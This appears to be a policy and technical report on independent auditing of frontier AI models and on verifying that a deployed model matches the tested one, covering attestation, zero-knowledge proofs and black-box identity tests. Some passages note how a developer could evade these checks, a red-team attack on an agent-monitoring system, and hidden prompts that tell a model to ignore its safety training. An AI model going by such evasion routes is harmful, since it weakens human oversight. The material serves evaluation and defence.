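*Frontier AI Auditing*, which staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped to write, proposes four assurance levels for audits. The first is a baseline that matched best practice at the start of 2026. At the second, which the paper recommends as the near-term goal for leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth.

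Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks close to the second level. OpenAI's agreements provide some material in more depth than the first level does, but each covers only part of the company. Neither company's arrangements would let an assessor rule out hidden checkpoints, because only the fourth level excludes that kind of deception.

### Trade secrets and the September pledge

Some trade secrets, such as how a developer trains a model, are relevant to how dangerous the model is, so disputes over redactions are hard to avoid even if both sides act in good faith.

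In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the reporting did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only for evaluators new to its systems. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

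More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting out the evaluators' own minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR's proposal of 14 October added private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

OpenAI's November terms drew criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio's site, quotes her and reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve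 OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Both limits affect the choice of checkpoints. An assessor that picks checkpoints by risk needs to know which ones worried the people who trained them, and the quickest way to find out would be to read staff messages or talk to staff privately.

Three safety researchers also regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They were closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had recently fired them. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators and called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". The three have a personal dispute with OpenAI, and Mother Jones's parent organization is suing the company. But the assessors' accounts support the central complaint. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

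OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the safety claims under review. This may be true for each narrow question, but it does not answer the point about the pledge, because an employee who notices something odd can usually pursue it without negotiating a new scope.

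Limited access can still produce important findings. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six weeks before announcing its own pilot, that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Even full access would not ensure that findings influence decisions.

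### What the law requires

Developers voluntarily signed the agreements described so far. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, in addition to doing their own testing.

A developer is exempt from the outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. It is also exempt if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

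The first exemption gives the developer a new reason to want a low score. In the running example, a result from a favourable checkpoint could help the developer argue that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, and so avoid the outside test that would have exposed the choice of checkpoint.

When outside evaluators take part, the Code entitles them to adequate access, information and time, but the developer appoints them and no clause lets them choose the checkpoint. After release, developers must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, with the same exemption for similarly safe models. This requirement stops the developer from choosing those two versions itself, but doesn't cover earlier checkpoints.

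The EU's AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A public body would then appoint the assessor and could write the plan and choose the settings. It might also be able to ask for particular versions, though the article does not mention checkpoints. Because the power is meant for investigating particular cases, most models will probably reach the market without such an evaluation.

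American law leaves developers more freedom. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer can comply with the disclosure rule by reporting that no outside evaluator took part, and it still chooses the model version, settings and test plan. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the California law and the EU Code.

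Two California bills from 2025 dealt with assessors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. The certifying body would have set the requirements, so the developer would no longer have controlled part of the plan. But if there were several approved bodies, a developer could have applied to the most lenient one. AB 1405 proposed a state register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report auditors' misconduct. That could improve the quality of auditors, but it would not give them any right to choose what they test.

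In a state audit measure such as Illinois's SB 315, the key provisions to check are those that determine who appoints the auditor and who selects the model versions. If a law only requires a developer to hire an independent auditor, the developer can still make both choices through the contract.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, is voluntary. The one-page document includes independent evaluation among four safety measures, but Reuters notes that it does not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. Since the Accord gives the assessor no particular rights, a company could also present a much weaker agreement as support for its commitments.

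### Who picks and pays the assessor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in India that tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their own assessors. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own assessors.

Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. They randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system, while the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

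Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers from independent technical colleges revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports matched these repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Many of the false reports gave values just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

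Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the reformed one. This suggests that the original system corrupted the reports, and that hiring better auditors would not have been enough. A score of 19% in the running example would deserve the same suspicion as a soot reading just under the limit, particularly if many developers reported scores just below their thresholds.

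The comparison with AI has several limits. The factories received all the main reforms together, so the trial cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the central pool or the repeat readings. Some AI assessors also already work without a fee. METR takes no payment for its assessments, and Transluce takes none for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and office space. But they still depend on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for this access. A central fund would not remove that dependence unless someone other than the developer also decided who got access.

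Repeat measurements are also harder to interpret. Suppose the assessor reports that the model succeeded on 17 of 100 tasks, and a second assessor finds 26 successes on another 100 tasks of the same kind. Even if the model's true success rate is the same in both tests, a gap of at least 9 points in either direction occurs about one time in eight. A single check would therefore rarely prove that the first assessor had been lax. Checking many assessments would show whether one assessor's scores were consistently low. To find out whether the first assessor had tried hard enough, the original tasks could be rerun with a larger token budget.

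A similar system for AI would also need enough assessors to choose from. With only three or four qualified organizations, some of which have worked closely with the developer for years, a random draw would change little. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. It also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US body that supervises auditors of listed companies.

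Factories in Gujarat could not refuse the auditor assigned to them because audits were compulsory. AI developers with voluntary agreements can reject an assessor they dislike, so assigning assessors at random would first require a law that makes assessment a condition of release.

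## Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

Even if an assessor chooses the right checkpoint and tests it well, the developer can release a different model. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that someone who prompts a hosted model receives only text and cannot tell which weights produced it.

Most research on this problem concerns providers that secretly save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the usual methods, such as running a smaller model, rounding the weights more coarsely, skipping layers or cutting the reasoning budget. In a dangerous capability assessment, the developer instead benefits if the tested version is weaker than the released one. An exact proof of identity would expose either kind of swap, but a check designed to detect savings may miss a swap that saves no money.

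### What counts as the same model

Suppose the assessor tests checkpoint 40, which solves 17 of the 100 cyber tasks, and the developer releases a weight file with the same hash. The developer could still make any of these changes:

| Setting | In the test | After release | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model to decline security work | Tells the model that its users are security professionals | The model attempts tasks it used to refuse |
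| Tools | None | Code runner and web browser | The model can try an attack, read the error and correct it |
| Numerical precision | The server rounds each weight to 4 bits as it loads the file | 16 bits | The model makes fewer errors |
| Reasoning effort | At most 10 million tokens per attempt | At most 100 million | The model can search for longer |

The weight file stays the same, but each change would probably raise the score, as a larger token budget did in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test.

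The proof must therefore identify the whole deployed configuration, which includes the weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards and serving software that users interact with. Song's design covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts, and the rules for picking each word and for stopping. For a danger test, the developer should add the tools, filters, token limits and any rule that sends some requests to another model. It can list all this in one file, a manifest, and hash the manifest separately from the weights. Outsiders can then see that the weights are unchanged if only the system prompt changes later.

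Users can often change some settings, such as the reasoning effort. The manifest should record the highest value they can choose, and the assessor should test at that value. If the manifest recorded only the defaults, the deployed model would still match it when a user raised the effort above the recorded level.

### Signed hashes and public logs

The next table compares four ways to link the tested configuration to the deployed one, ordered from weakest and cheapest to strongest and most expensive.

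| Method | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash | Who claimed to have tested or released which file | The developer, to run that file | Minutes of computing |
| Public log | Also that nobody later altered or deleted the claim | The developer, and outsiders who watch the log | Little more |
| Enclave attestation | Approved software handled the file inside a secure chip | The chip's maker | Small on some graphics chips, large on ordinary processors |
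| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced this output | The mathematics and the proof software | Tens to hundreds of times the cost of the output itself |

A signed hash works much like the hash of an assessment plan:

1. The assessor hashes the weights and the manifest that it is about to test.
2. After the test, it signs a statement containing the hashes and the score. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce, and that anyone can check with the matching public key.
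3. At release, the developer signs a statement that its service runs the files with those hashes.
4. Anyone can compare the two statements.

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and hash them to confirm which file it released. With a closed model, outsiders must trust the developer for step 3. An assessor that tests the model over the internet never holds the files, so it must also trust the hashes in step 1. The developer would at least have signed any false statement, which could help a regulator or a court. An assessor working inside the company could also pick a production server at random and hash the weights it has loaded, although this checks only one server at one moment.

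A developer can also remove a signed statement from its website or show different statements to different people. A transparency log, a public list that only grows, makes this visible. The log's operator hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. Any change to an old entry changes the root. Proving that a particular entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. Outsiders must compare the roots they receive, or the operator could show them different logs undetected. Web browsers already use such logs to help catch false website certificates.

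If the assessor logs every checkpoint it tests, with the settings and the score, the developer cannot present the lowest of ten scores as the only one. Anyone could also notice a released hash with no test result. But the log does not show which file the developer's servers are running.

### Attestation from a secure enclave

An enclave is a shielded area of a computer in which the hardware encrypts the memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter what happens there. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software it is running, as follows:

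1. The chip loads the software into the enclave and computes a hash of it.
2. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a key that its maker vouches for.
4. The verifier checks the result.

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) divides step 4 into three checks. The signature must trace back to the chip's maker, the hash must match that of software the verifier already trusts, and the random number must be the one the verifier sent. The last check stops the developer from replaying an old attestation.

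The hash in step 1 covers the software at launch, but the weights are often loaded later. The approved software must therefore hash the weights too and put that hash in a second signed record. Bicakci's design, for public agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications, produces such a record for each application. The record links the original document, the model, the scoring instructions and the output.

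### Attestable Audits, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied this method to safety tests. In their design, the developer does not have to show the auditor the weights, and the auditor does not have to show the developer the test:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. A new enclave starts from published software and creates a pair of encryption keys. It issues an attestation covering the software and the public key.
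3. The developer checks the attestation, then encrypts the model so that only the enclave can read it. The auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither the model nor the test code can tamper with the rest of the software.
5. The enclave hashes the model and the test and signs a record linking both to the score.
6. The enclave publishes the record in a transparency log and shuts down.

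This would help an assessor keep its tasks fresh, because the developer could run them without reading them. Anyone who builds the system should check step 5, because Schnabl and colleagues describe the signed record as covering the score, but in their pseudocode the signing step receives only the hashes of the model and the test.

A second enclave lets users check that the model answering them is the one that was audited. It downloads the audit records and includes them in its own attestation. When the developer loads a model, the enclave hashes it and stops if the hash differs from the one in the records. Each reply then comes with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. If a model with a reassuring score helps someone carry out a serious attack, a regulator could learn from the record that the audit missed something.

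The design has a separate procedure for compressed models. Enclaves have limited memory, so a developer may need to quantize the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. An enclave can do this itself, hash both versions, and sign a record that the compressed one came from the original. The developer may then deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one.

For a danger test, this is the weakest part of the design, because the compressed model may be less capable. The prototype ran Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters (weights), on 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks:

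| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four cores without an enclave, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues attribute the 7.5-point gap between the first and last rows to precision and to how much text the model could process at once. In a separate comparison, 4-bit and 8-bit versions differed by only about one point among readable answers. But if the larger gap carried over to the cyber test, a model that solves 24 tasks at full precision would solve only 16 or 17 in the enclave and appear below the threshold. The signed record proves where the compressed model came from, but not that the original would get the same score.

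At the prices in the table, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a graphics chip (GPU). The ratio of 21.7 that Schnabl and colleagues give is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, a single attempt that used the full 100 million tokens in the example plan would take 1.7 years.

Most of this delay comes from using ordinary processors. An earlier study that Song cites found that, on one type of GPU with a built-in enclave, the protection reduced output by 2.9% with 64 requests at a time and by 15.4% with one. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a full system on such chips could cost as little as five times the normal amount. In a cyber test, the model would also need tools and target computers. These would have to run inside the enclave, or the signed record would have to cover what they sent to the model.

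### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case, the statement is that a particular model produced a particular output. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes the basic exchange, in which the developer publishes a commitment to its weights and later sends a proof with each reply. A commitment is a short code, such as a hash, that fixes the weights without disclosing them. In more detail:

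1. The developer commits to the weights of the tested model.
2. It runs the model on the user's prompt and records the intermediate numbers.
3. It commits to those numbers too.
4. The proof software expresses the model's calculations as equations and tests them at random points. It derives these points from the commitments, so the developer cannot know them before it has fixed its numbers.
5. The verifier checks the answers against the commitments, without seeing the weights.

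Checking at random points saves most of the computation. A language model spends much of its time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To check a claimed product Y = XW, Wang's system turns each side into a polynomial in one variable, z, with the entries of the product as its coefficients. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d values of z. Suppose the product has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 2²⁴ entries, and z can take 2¹²⁴ values. A wrong product then passes a check at one random z with probability below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If X and W are the same size, computing their product normally takes about 69 billion multiplications, but checking it takes only about 34 million.

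Nobody has to trust a chip maker, but the assessor must still confirm that the commitment matches the model it tested. Otherwise, the developer could commit to an untested model and give valid proofs that every reply came from that model.

### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (2024), South and colleagues proposed applying such proofs to test results. A zk-SNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth with the verifier. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described this approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own.

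By late 2026, researchers could prove the outputs of much larger models. The next table draws on figures that Song and Solberg report for their own and other systems, including FlashProve, which Anthropic released in 2026. The table also includes the system in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves only a sample of a model's blocks.

| System | Model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
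|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds on one GPU | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds | Yes |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama 2, 70 billion | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 blocks | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | No |
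| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU | Yes |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tests differ in length, hardware and what they prove. The 70-billion-parameter result comes from a single run. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, and FlashProve by default checks only one token of output per proof. Wang designed a system to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

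Developers' own figures may also be hard to reproduce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a test of the public version of zkLLM on somewhat different hardware and settings. The projected time for a 32-layer model was 25.5 minutes, about 1.9 times the published time for the 13-billion-parameter model. Among the published systems the paper surveys, the two that reported a comparison took between about 10 and 1,000 times as long as running the model normally.

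Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The example plan allows up to 30 billion tokens for one checkpoint, so proving all of them would cost about $470,000. The true figure would probably be higher, because a hacking attempt can run far beyond 16,384 tokens, the length of Sable's longest test. Sable would also be unsuitable for a closed model, because its proofs would leak the weights after about 20,000 uses, and proving all 30 billion tokens would take more than seven million.

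Proof systems also need exact whole numbers, but ordinary servers use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can change slightly with the chip or the number of requests handled at once. So Solberg proves the output of an integer version of each model. For Qwen2.5, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proof therefore covers the tested model only if the assessor tests the integer version and the developer serves it to users.

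Song's system instead accepts ordinary arithmetic within a tolerance, and proves a random sample of the calculations and output tokens. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without detection. Song chose these settings to catch cruder ways of saving money, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, and accepts that they miss a provider that mixes two models to save up to half the cost. But a developer could use the same gap to hide a dangerous model rather than to save money, by letting an untested model write nearly half of each reply. Lowering the share of tokens that can be replaced undetected from a half to a tenth would take 6.6 times as many samples. Even at the default settings, proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as producing it.

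Song therefore suggests proving only about 1% of replies, chosen at random after the provider has committed to them. A developer that answered 300 requests with an untested model would have a 95% chance of having at least one of those replies checked (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

### AFTune and sampled recomputation

AFTune uses less computation by repeating only parts of the original calculation inside an enclave. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed it for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune and run a model whose weights they cannot see. These customers want to know that the company used the agreed data and then served the resulting model.

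AFTune divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and, for fine-tuning, a few training steps. The company stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and must send the customer their hashes before it learns which blocks will be checked. The customer then picks some blocks at random. An enclave loads only those blocks, repeats the calculations and compares the results with the stored numbers.

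The chance of catching a change follows the same formula as drawing checkpoints from a list. If the company has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten, the chance of detection is about 65%. Jin and colleagues calculated the odds for several kinds of tampering with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model:

| Tampering | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
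| Skipping half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Replacing every layer at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Changing 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

AFTune would therefore catch a large substitution more easily than a small edit, even when it checks only a single reply. If a 32-layer model is divided into eight blocks, checking any one block should reveal that the developer has swapped the whole model, but a single check finds an edit confined to one block only one time in eight.

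Recording and hashing added 11% to 28% to the training time of a 14-billion-parameter model, depending on block size. In the middle setting, which added 17%, the company had to store 206 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would need about 100 terabytes.

Low numerical precision is a serious obstacle to verifying replies. With the 16-bit numbers that Jin and colleagues tested, normal rounding differences between machines were so large that a malicious change could go undetected among them. They recommend at least 32-bit numbers, which reduced the differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A developer that serves its model with 16-bit or smaller numbers would have to switch to higher precision, which would make the model somewhat slower and use more memory. They note that the developer would also struggle to calculate a malicious change while a user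 waits for a reply, but they don't count that as a guarantee.

### Models that run on many chips

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so an enclave on a single GPU cannot hold them. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GPU enclaves could not yet work together across several chips. In 2026, Jin and colleagues described GPU enclaves as only now emerging and support on other AI chips as inconsistent. The method also depends on the developer's hardware, because, as Song points out, GPU attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

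An enclave spread over 64 chips would need an attestation from each chip, encrypted links between the chips, and a signed record of which weights each chip holds. If one chip were left out, the developer could run altered layers on it. AFTune avoids this by checking one block at a time on an ordinary processor, but Jin and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Developers have their own reasons to build such enclaves, which also protect weights from theft and keep users' prompts private. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces joint research with both aims. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it approves. A developer that already has an enclave could offer attestations to an assessor at little extra cost.

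Zero-knowledge proofs are further from routine use. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls even the systems companies have built "early-stage infrastructure". For a frontier model, an assessor can realistically ask today for signed hashes of the weights and manifest, a public log entry for every tested version, and the right to inspect randomly chosen servers. Without that access, outsiders can only compare the deployed model's answers statistically with those of the tested version.

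### A genuine score from a poor test

Attestation, like registration, cannot make a poor test valid. If the assessor left on safeguards that should have been off, an enclave will still sign the low score. Bicakci makes this point about grant decisions, where attestation shows which model processed which input but not that the model made a good decision.

The proofs also cover only the systems that produce them. A developer could attest to every reply from its public service while its own staff used an untested and more capable model. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protection of commercial enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several of the published attacks. They suggest running an audit on enclaves from several makers so that readers can choose which attestation to believe, but every extra maker adds another system through which the weights or the test could leak.

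### Updates and permitted changes

Developers often update a model after release, and any change to the weights means the deployed model's hash no longer matches that of the tested one. Requiring a full new assessment for every update would give developers a reason to delay security fixes, and assessors would soon run out of time. But if updates never triggered a new assessment, the original proof would be of little use after a few weeks.

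If the tested and deployed versions are not identical, a developer could prove that they differ only in a permitted way. Schnabl and colleagues' record of compression is one example. AFTune could provide another by showing that the released version was made by fine-tuning the tested checkpoint on declared data. Zero-knowledge proofs of training also exist but are less mature. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives time estimates for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but these are sums of the times for separate operations on artificial data.

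Such a proof limits what the developer changed, but it doesn't limit the effect. Because a little fine-tuning can undo safety training, a brief and fully documented update could matter more than a long one. The rules should therefore depend on the kind of change:

| Change | Evidence | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt | Same weight hash, with both prompts open to the assessor | Short retest |
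| Compression by a named method | Attested record of the conversion | Keep the score if the assessor tested the uncompressed version |
| Fine-tuning on declared data | Sampled recomputation or a proof of training | Retest with safeguards off |
| New tools or a higher token limit | New manifest | Full retest |
| New training run | None that links it to the tested model | New assessment |

The safest starting point is to test the most capable form of the model, with full precision, the highest reasoning effort and no safeguards. Permitted changes that weaken the model are then unlikely to make the score misleading. If the assessor tested a compressed model with strict safeguards, even a small change could make the released version more dangerous than the one tested.

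Small changes can also add up. If each update raises the model's true success rate by half a percentage point, a model that starts at 17% reaches the 20% threshold after six updates. A retest on 100 tasks would rarely reveal this 3-point rise, since the standard error of a single score is almost 4 points. The developer should therefore compare each update with the last version that had a full assessment, not with the previous update. The rules should also require a new full assessment after a set date or number of updates.

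## Checking the deployed model from outside

If a developer offers no cryptographic proof, outsiders can still compare the public service's answers with those of the tested model. A single answer reveals little, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. But when the same prompts are repeated many times, how often each answer appears differs from model to model. The tester therefore checks whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer to a prompt is as likely from one source as from the other.

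### The two-sample test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this question into a statistical test:

1. The tester takes 25 short passages from Wikipedia and asks both the reference model and the service to continue each one about ten times, with the same settings.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which the two texts match.
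3. It averages these counts for pairs from the reference model, for pairs from the service, and for pairs with one answer from each.
4. It adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third to get a distance.
5. It shuffles the two sets of answers together, splits them at random and recalculates the distance, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

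Suppose that, on average, two answers from the tested model match at 20 of 50 positions, two answers from the service also match at 20, and an answer from the tested model matches one from the service at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If both sources were the same model, all three averages would be about 20 and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern). It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested on Wikipedia, so an identity test does not need dangerous prompts.

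In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a hosted model) through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could generate their own reference answers. In audits that cost less than $1 each, they found that 11 endpoints differed from the originals. One company's Llama 3 differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

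Compression or a wrongly implemented setting can also cause a difference, so finding one does not prove dishonesty. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any such change. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine, whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares this interest and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Small changes and mixed traffic

Six months later, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of catching providers that secretly swap models, with mostly negative results. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed version with 8-bit weights were right 48% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier had reached about 98% in earlier work on telling entirely different models apart. Benchmarks also helped little. On a general knowledge test,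 the largest Llama 3 model in the study scored 78.2% uncompressed and 77.8% compressed.

Mixing models makes detection harder still. When a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the two-sample test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than for an unchanged model. If a developer sent one request in 100 to a different model, an audit of 250 requests would receive two or three answers from that model on average, too few to shift the distribution noticeably. The requests sent to the different model could still be those from the customers most interested in cyberattacks.

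Changes that weaken a model's refusals matter more in a danger test than mild compression, and they are easier to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reliably caught hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training. They also detected fine-tuning on harmful examples after one pass through 500 of them. But neither their method nor the two they compared it with reliably caught compressed, 8-bit versions of two of the three models they tried. Missing such mild compression may do little harm, because it hardly changes what the model can do.

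The test sends the service 100 ordinary user prompts, once each. The tester runs the reference model 100 times on each prompt and uses it to score every answer, including the service's, by how unexpected the words are under that model's predictions. For each prompt, the tester then ranks the service's answer among the reference model's 100. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly, and if they differ, the ranks tend to bunch together. The method needs the reference model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models, but an assessor with access inside a company could use it on a closed one.

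### Differences that have nothing to do with the model

The same weights can produce different answers on different machines. Cai and colleagues tried to remove randomness by making two models always choose the most likely next word. Across 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own computers. They attribute the mismatches to chips that do not always calculate the same way and to differences in the providers' software.

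Formatting can also cause a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues found that one service left out the space at the start of each answer. The two-sample test flagged this service every time, but only 21% of the time after they restored the space.

The configuration behind a fixed model name also changes. OpenAI has included a code in some responses to identify the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt to six model names over two months and collected 69,600 of these codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, even when the name included a date that customers take to mean a fixed version. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, so a new code does not prove that the weights changed. A test that detects every small change would probably raise many alarms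 over routine maintenance.

Frequent testing adds false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag an unchanged model about 18 times a year. The tester can set a stricter threshold for flagging a change or wait for a difference to persist, but either choice means detecting real changes later.

### Cheaper tests from 2026

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts to which two different first words are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, a tiny change to the model can shift its answers towards one of them. The tester finds such prompts by sending short random ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer.

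On open models with up to 9 billion parameters, this method scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of fine-tuning, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team then watched 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One provider confirmed in its change log that it had redirected requests to a different model with twice as many parameters. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.52 a year on average.

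The method compares a service's current behavior with its earlier behavior. It can show that the model changed, but not that the model on the first day was the one the assessor tested. It also requires access to the first word a model writes, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, instead ask a model to pick from a list of numbers, letters or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, so 50 answers to each of five such prompts give a recognizable pattern. The researchers tried all 240 possible swaps among 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For every swap, the average result was clearly different from that of a service running the model it claimed. For the four models they used to study costs, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, at $0.003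 to $0.048 per audit. But changed settings could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same.

| Method | What the tester sends | Basis for comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 25 prompts, about ten times each | Answers from the tested model | Mixed traffic hides a swap |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 ordinary prompts, once each | The tested model's weights | Misses some 8-bit versions |
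| Chauvin and colleagues | Five very short prompts, three times each | Earlier answers from the same service | Hidden reasoning can block it |
| Miao and colleagues | Five multiple-choice prompts, 50 times each | 1,000 stored answers per prompt | Reacts to changed settings |

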